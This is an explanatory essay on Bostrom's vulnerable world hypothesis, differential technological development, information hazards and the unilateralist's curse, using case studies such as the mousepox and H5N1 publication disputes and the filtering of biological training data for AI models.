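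States could permit assemblers while temporarily limiting their uses and thoroughly monitoring compliance. A coalition would try to persuade any country that refused to join, and would use force as a last resort. Bostrom argued that going ahead without adequate regulation would itself be an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the coalition should use no more force than necessary and might owe the country's people compensation.

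The argument for force depends heavily on the forecast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, noted the lack of consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. A coalition following Bostrom's advice could attack a country over a weapon that nobody can build. Bostrom would answer that people can only act on their best estimate. For that reason he counted the ignition of the atmosphere in 1945 as an existential risk, although it was never possible. The threat of force could also backfire by giving a government that wants assemblers a reason to develop them in secret.

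Defences against terrorists would not end the danger. Drawing on work by the physicist Mark Gubrud, Bostrom argued that nanotechnology could also destabilize relations between states through arms-race instability, where each side's best move is always to build more weapons, and crisis instability, where each side's best move in a crisis is to strike first. Crisis instability is essentially the "safe first strike" in Bostrom's 2019 paper, a Type-2a vulnerability, with nanotechnology in place of nuclear missiles.

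### Drexler's active shields

Bostrom had in mind a defence from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, credits the same book with the first discussion of how to develop molecular replicators safely. The idea of regulating uses also appeared in Drexler's circle. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a later book that he co-wrote, separates experimental devices from products approved by regulators, which special-purpose machines could then make cheaply for everyone.

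Joy and Bostrom both knew of the shield proposal but reached opposite conclusions. Joy thought the shield would be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also thought that shields against any of his three technologies would come too late, so he called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative". Bostrom accepted that the shield would come late but still expected it to end the danger, so he looked for ways to shorten the wait.

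### Why the order of invention matters

Bostrom judged that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has "lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance". This description anticipates the semi-anarchic default condition. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal.

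Even if a ban can only delay a technology, people can still influence how fast each technology develops and sometimes which comes first. Bostrom called this approach differential technological development. For biology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" made them. This exception is a problem because every country is likely to consider itself responsible.

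The principle is compatible with a fairly strong form of technological determinism. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, a defense is more useful if it is invented before the danger it protects against. In 2019 Bostrom used the same reasoning against scientists who say that someone else will make the discovery anyway. He argued that their work is a waste of time and money if it doesn't change the date of the discovery, and that if it does, even a month may matter.

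A simple model shows how much. Suppose that civilization faces a constant hazard h of devastation per year from the moment a weapon exists, and that a full defence arrives after g years. The chance of getting through the gap is e^(−hg), so the risk is

1 − e^(−hg).

The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows h for any real technology.

| Gap before the defence arrives | Hazard of 2% a year | Hazard of 1% a year | Hazard of 0.2% a year |
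|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 years | 33% | 18% | 4% |
| 100 years | 86% | 63% | 18% |

If the risk of devastation is 2 per cent a year, cutting the gap from 20 years to 10 reduces the total risk from 33 to 18 per cent. Cutting the 20-year gap by one month instead reduces the risk by about 0.11 percentage points. If devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's 2019 threshold, that one-month cut saves about 1.3 million lives in expectation.

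The bottom row shows why Bostrom wrote in 2019 that reordering alone does not solve long-lasting vulnerabilities. Some defences may be far harder to develop than the weapons they counter, and others may be impossible. If the gap is 100 years, bringing the defence forward by ten years only lowers the risk from 86 to 83 per cent. If no defence ever arrives, any constant hazard eventually brings the risk close to certainty. The only remedy then is to reduce the hazard itself, and over a 100-year gap it would have to fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent a year to give the same 18 per cent risk as a 10-year gap at the original hazard. To reduce the hazard, the 2019 article turns to policing and governance.

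Treating the hazard as constant is a simplification, because a new weapon may at first need rare skills and equipment. The hazard could therefore start low and rise as the technology spreads. The last years of the gap would then be the most dangerous, and an early defence would be worth more than it is in the model.

### Telling the balls apart

Reordering inventions makes no sense in the original image of the urn, because nobody knows the colour of a ball before drawing it. Bostrom therefore changed the image in 2019, giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that touching a ball can give a clue to its colour. Elastic bands connect some of the balls, because one discovery tends to bring others with it. The urn is long and tubular, because some inventions have to come before others. A crowd of prospectors is reaching in, hoping for "gold and glory, and citations".

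How well the principle of differential technological development works depends on how well people can predict whether a technology will be harmful before it is invented. Bostrom's clearest example of a technology that looks harmful in advance is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. It could make bomb material easier to produce in a small, inconspicuous plant, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would outweigh that risk. Disease monitoring is a fairly clear example of a technology that looks beneficial.

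Much of biology is harder to classify. The 2002 paper describes how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. A reviewer checking the proposal for signs of a weapon would have found none in its purpose. Surveillance is also hard to classify. Bostrom recommended it in 2002 as a broadly protective technology, but he acknowledged in a footnote that it can also serve a dictator, and he favoured a system in which citizens can monitor the people who run it.

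The 2019 article refers in passing to David Collingridge, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change its course fairly easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos made a similar objection to Joy, which the Foresight Institute excerpted in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He argued that people can't say even in hindsight whether cars have been good or bad on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance.

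This dilemma is a stronger objection to broad relinquishment than to reordering. Deciding to give up cars would require judging all their effects, whereas deciding to develop disease monitoring before a cheaper route to bomb material requires comparing only two fairly specific uses. But the dilemma does apply to reordering when a danger is unforeseen. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, physicists in 1932 had no reason to fear metal, glass and batteries. Differential technological development could therefore have done little about this scenario, which is his most vivid example of a black ball.

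### Later versions

In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguished three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Defensive technologies limit the harm that another technology does, safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, and substitutes offer similar benefits at lower risk. Substitutes are an important addition to Bostrom's account because they reduce demand for the risky technology, as when low-emission energy makes it easier to give up fossil fuels.

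Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. He emphasizes speeding up defences more than slowing anything down, and he prefers defences that don't require a powerful central authority. He and Bostrom both favour advancing defensive technologies, but they would build very different institutions to do it.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen sees considerable overlap between the two and thinks they leave the same problem unsolved. Bostrom addresses his advice to altruists who care about the long term, but markets undersupply safety because a company that protects everyone cannot charge everyone for it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, as a carbon tax does. But the tax would have to cover harms that have not happened yet, so whoever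 set the rate would face Collingridge's problem again.

### Mirror life

The campaign against mirror life is a recent attempt at relinquishment in Joy's sense. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread with few natural predators. They argued that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders should not support the attempt.

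Their proposal follows Kurzweil's advice about scope by targeting whole self-replicating organisms while allowing research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. It also avoids the main obstacle Bostrom identified in 2002, because there is no large market for mirror bacteria. The scientists thought the ability to make them was probably at least a decade away and would take a large investment, so few laboratories would have to hold back.

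These advantages make mirror life an unusually easy test of restraint. If scientists continue to hold back, that will show they can give up a narrow goal when they foresee the danger early and lose little by stopping. It would be much weaker evidence that they could give up a profitable technology. The *Science* article had no legal force, and restraint would become harder to maintain if related research made a mirror cell cheap to build.

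### Superintelligence as a defence

In 2002 Bostrom applied the principle to artificial intelligence. He wanted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, to arrive early. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction, but he thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. A superintelligence that arrived before nanotechnology could speed up the design of defences against it, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

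The argument depends on whether the risk from superintelligence is the same in either order. Suppose that risk is 10 per cent, each year of the nanotechnology gap carries a 2 per cent risk, and superintelligence would shorten the gap from 20 years to two. The combined risk is then about 40 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and 14 per cent if superintelligence does. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 40 per cent, the combined risk when it comes first is 42 per cent, slightly higher than when nanotechnology does.

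In a footnote to his 2019 paper, Bostrom presents a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

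## How true information can cause harm

Anyone who asks scientists to give up or delay a dangerous technology has to say which one, and naming it may show an attacker where to look. In his 2011 paper, Bostrom treats this as one of many ways knowledge can do harm.

### What counts as an information hazard

Bostrom restricts the term "information hazard" to true information. False information can also kill people, for instance by persuading them that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but he thinks many such harms are obvious. He also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country, and he does not count rightful harm as a risk. A tip that lets the police arrest a criminal is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

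Bostrom sorts information hazards in two overlapping ways, by how the information travels and by what it does. Most of his categories have nothing to do with weapons. They range from spoilt film endings and copycat suicides to insurance markets that collapse because customers know more about their own health than insurers do. His 2019 argument relies on only a few of them, and three of these concern how information travels:

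- Data hazard: specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough, because a capable developer can work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it.
- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but someone draws attention to it. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a public debate about a country's worst weaknesses narrows the search.

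Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a more serious example, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterrorism programme.

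The other two categories concern the information's effects. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger. A country's own weapons research can do this when spies steal the designs or rivals copy what they see. Bostrom suggests that such spying and copying may limit a country's lead over its enemies to about one generation of weapons. Faster research would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without widening the lead.

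A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates a capability that many people could misuse or that could cause a severe accident, even if no rivalry already exists. Bostrom's example is physics before 1945. Many physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery, then found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His later "easy nukes" case is also a development hazard, since the discovery endangers everyone no matter who makes it.

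### Two responses to the hazards

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the harm. His 2011 paper does not argue for censorship, and it suggests that the remedy may be to publish more when the danger comes from partial knowledge.

He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many officials get their power mainly from access to secrets and so, unsurprisingly, regard publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz believed that a country would become militarily stronger by being open in peacetime, even if its rivals were not.

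The paper ends by contrasting the kind of restraint Joy proposed with a commitment to free inquiry. Under restraint, society would decide which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede. Scholars tend to favour their own subjects, so outsiders would take part in these decisions.

The case for free inquiry is that any power to restrict it is also dangerous. Bostrom adds that people who choose openness can hope for a transparent society, where constant surveillance of everyone, "the watchmen included", would prevent the worst misuse of new technology. He thus presented surveillance in 2011 as a way to keep knowledge free, eight years before he discussed it at length as a defence against black balls.

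Bostrom thinks that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is an information hazard he calls a "norm hazard", which arises when information disrupts the shared expectations that support a good norm. People in an honest society, for example, are honest partly because they expect others to be. If scientists made convenient exceptions to truthful reporting, they might weaken the norm everywhere. But the norm already survives many exceptions, and Bostrom lists military secrets, patient confidentiality and the ignorance that placebo trials require. A narrow, well-understood restriction therefore need not destroy it.

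### Szilard's dilemma

In the 2019 article, Bostrom's Szilard faces a dilemma as soon as he discovers the easy bomb. Few physicists will listen if he asks them to stop publishing but won't say why, and explaining his reasons would spread the dangerous idea.

Even if his friends kept quiet, others could still rediscover the secret. A government ban on the research would create an attention hazard. Some people who guessed the secret would tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban might publish it to prove that the ban was useless, and spies would carry it abroad.

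Real physicists behaved in much the same way. Before the Manhattan Project began, Szilard persuaded some colleagues to withhold their work on fission, but others wanted to publish or regarded openness as sacred. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He first vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project.

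### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat acted alone for what he thought was the common good. Bostrom and his two co-authors call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action decides whether it happens, and that person is likely to be too optimistic.

Suppose that 20 research groups have made the same dangerous discovery, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

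1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The same formula applies to attempts by many capable attackers, but here nobody means any harm. Each group decides correctly 95 per cent of the time. To reduce the overall chance of publication to 5 per cent, each group's chance of error would have to fall to about 0.26 per cent.

The 2016 paper derives the error rate from a simple model in which each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. With five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent. People who read the same evidence and share the same prejudices will tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the curse weaker.

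Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning people become less willing to act alone. They could hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how one would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, had agreed on guidelines the following year. People could also share evidence until they all agree, but when the evidence is itself the hazard, they face Szilard's dilemma again.

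The paper also raises an objection to its own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them presumably disapproved. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Neither argument rests on a systematic count. Even if mavericks had a good record, it would offer limited reassurance about a black ball, because one disclosure could do more harm than all the earlier ones did good.

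In 2019 Bostrom cites the unilateralist's curse in a note on why someone would reveal the secret of the easy bomb. He concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure" and turns to policing, which could still stop attackers after the secret is out. But by his own reasoning about the timing of inventions, even a month's delay can be valuable, so a stopgap may be well worth having. Policing would not remove the need for secrecy, because the people watching for preparations would have to know what to look for, and any of them could leak it.

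### Mousepox and avian flu

Two disputes in biology show how scientists and governments have handled information hazards. The first concerned Australian mousepox research, published in 2001, that Bostrom had discussed in 2002. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the results could help someone make a weapon. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another team might otherwise create a similar danger without realizing it.

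Other scientists at the same institution replied that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse.

The second dispute began in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in the United States and Japan, separately studied whether H5N1 bird flu could become contagious among mammals. Both concluded that it could. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the United States government, recommended against publishing their papers, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict publication. Researchers stopped this type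 of work under a moratorium. In 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published. Most of the research later resumed under new rules that required proposals to be reviewed before they were funded.

By 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases of H5N1, 454 of them fatal. Supporters of publication argued that the results would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature. Opponents thought publication would make it much easier for an attacker to create a damaging strain. Lewis and colleagues considered the argument largely unresolved.

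Both disputes fit Bostrom's expectation that suppression usually fails. He suggests the flu controversy drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. But the two disputes are a biased sample, because successful suppression may leave no public record, as Bostrom acknowledges. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising result and published nothing. Nobody knows how many such cases there have been, so two famous failures are weak evidence of how often secrecy works.

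The lack of any known attack based on either set of papers is also only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because attackers may have lacked the skill to use the results and could still acquire it. Lewis and colleagues recommend assessing the danger before the work begins, when scientists can still decide not to do it. When the flu dispute began, the results already existed and Fouchier had presented his at a conference.

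### The case for openness

Secrecy can also prevent people from developing countermeasures and make it harder to find out how serious a danger is. In 2013 researchers reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original report and showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

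The second argument for openness is that secrecy makes governments less accountable. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Its staff believed that secrecy let a small group of experts run nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom accepts that someone might publish the secret of the easy bomb for the same reason, since a government that used secret information to justify drastic measures would be dangerously unaccountable.

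Lewis and colleagues agree that secrecy can backfire, but they argue that whether openness is safer depends on who the likely attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers would probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it mainly helps the defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, publication could give them something they would never have found.

Bostrom's point about independent rediscovery needs qualifying, because a second expert who makes a dangerous discovery doesn't help an amateur attacker unless the expert also spreads it. Secrecy could therefore keep working against the weakest attackers long after it had failed against governments.

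Lewis and colleagues suggest looking for options between full publication and full secrecy, such as vetting who gets access to particular information. This would answer much of the argument about countermeasures, because qualified researchers could still work on them. It would be a weaker answer to the argument about accountability, because the public would have to trust whoever decides who is qualified.

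### Biological data and AI models

Recent proposals apply this kind of restricted access to the data used to train AI models of biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have called for safeguards against the misuse of such models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal, which would divide new data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code inside a secure system and take out only results that had passed a check.

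The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how such controls would have worked early in the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials had recognized the outbreak, but not in the first days of an epidemic, when its importance is unclear.

Some developers already leave sensitive data out of training. ESM3's developers excluded many viral proteins from the training data for the open version of their protein model, and Evo 2's developers trained their genome model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the effect by training protein models of different sizes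 with and without viral data. When trained on all the data, the largest model was much better than the smallest at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Without viral proteins in the training data, the same increase in size brought only 36 per cent of that improvement for viral proteins but 99 per cent for other proteins.

The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 60 per cent, and most of the lost performance came from one family of viruses. Further training on the missing data also restored it with few resources.

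Filtering has similar effects on general language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that it reduced a model's score to chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats, with no apparent overall loss of ability in other subjects.

Filtering a model's training data therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download the missing data and train the model on it. This is a reason to control new data at the source, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, but they can't withdraw data that is already public. They also assume that a model needs data about dangerous viruses to become good at predicting or designing them, and accept that they would have to revise their scheme if models could learn enough from unrestricted data. Secrecy would then fail again through independent rediscovery, because an AI model could work out what had been withheld.
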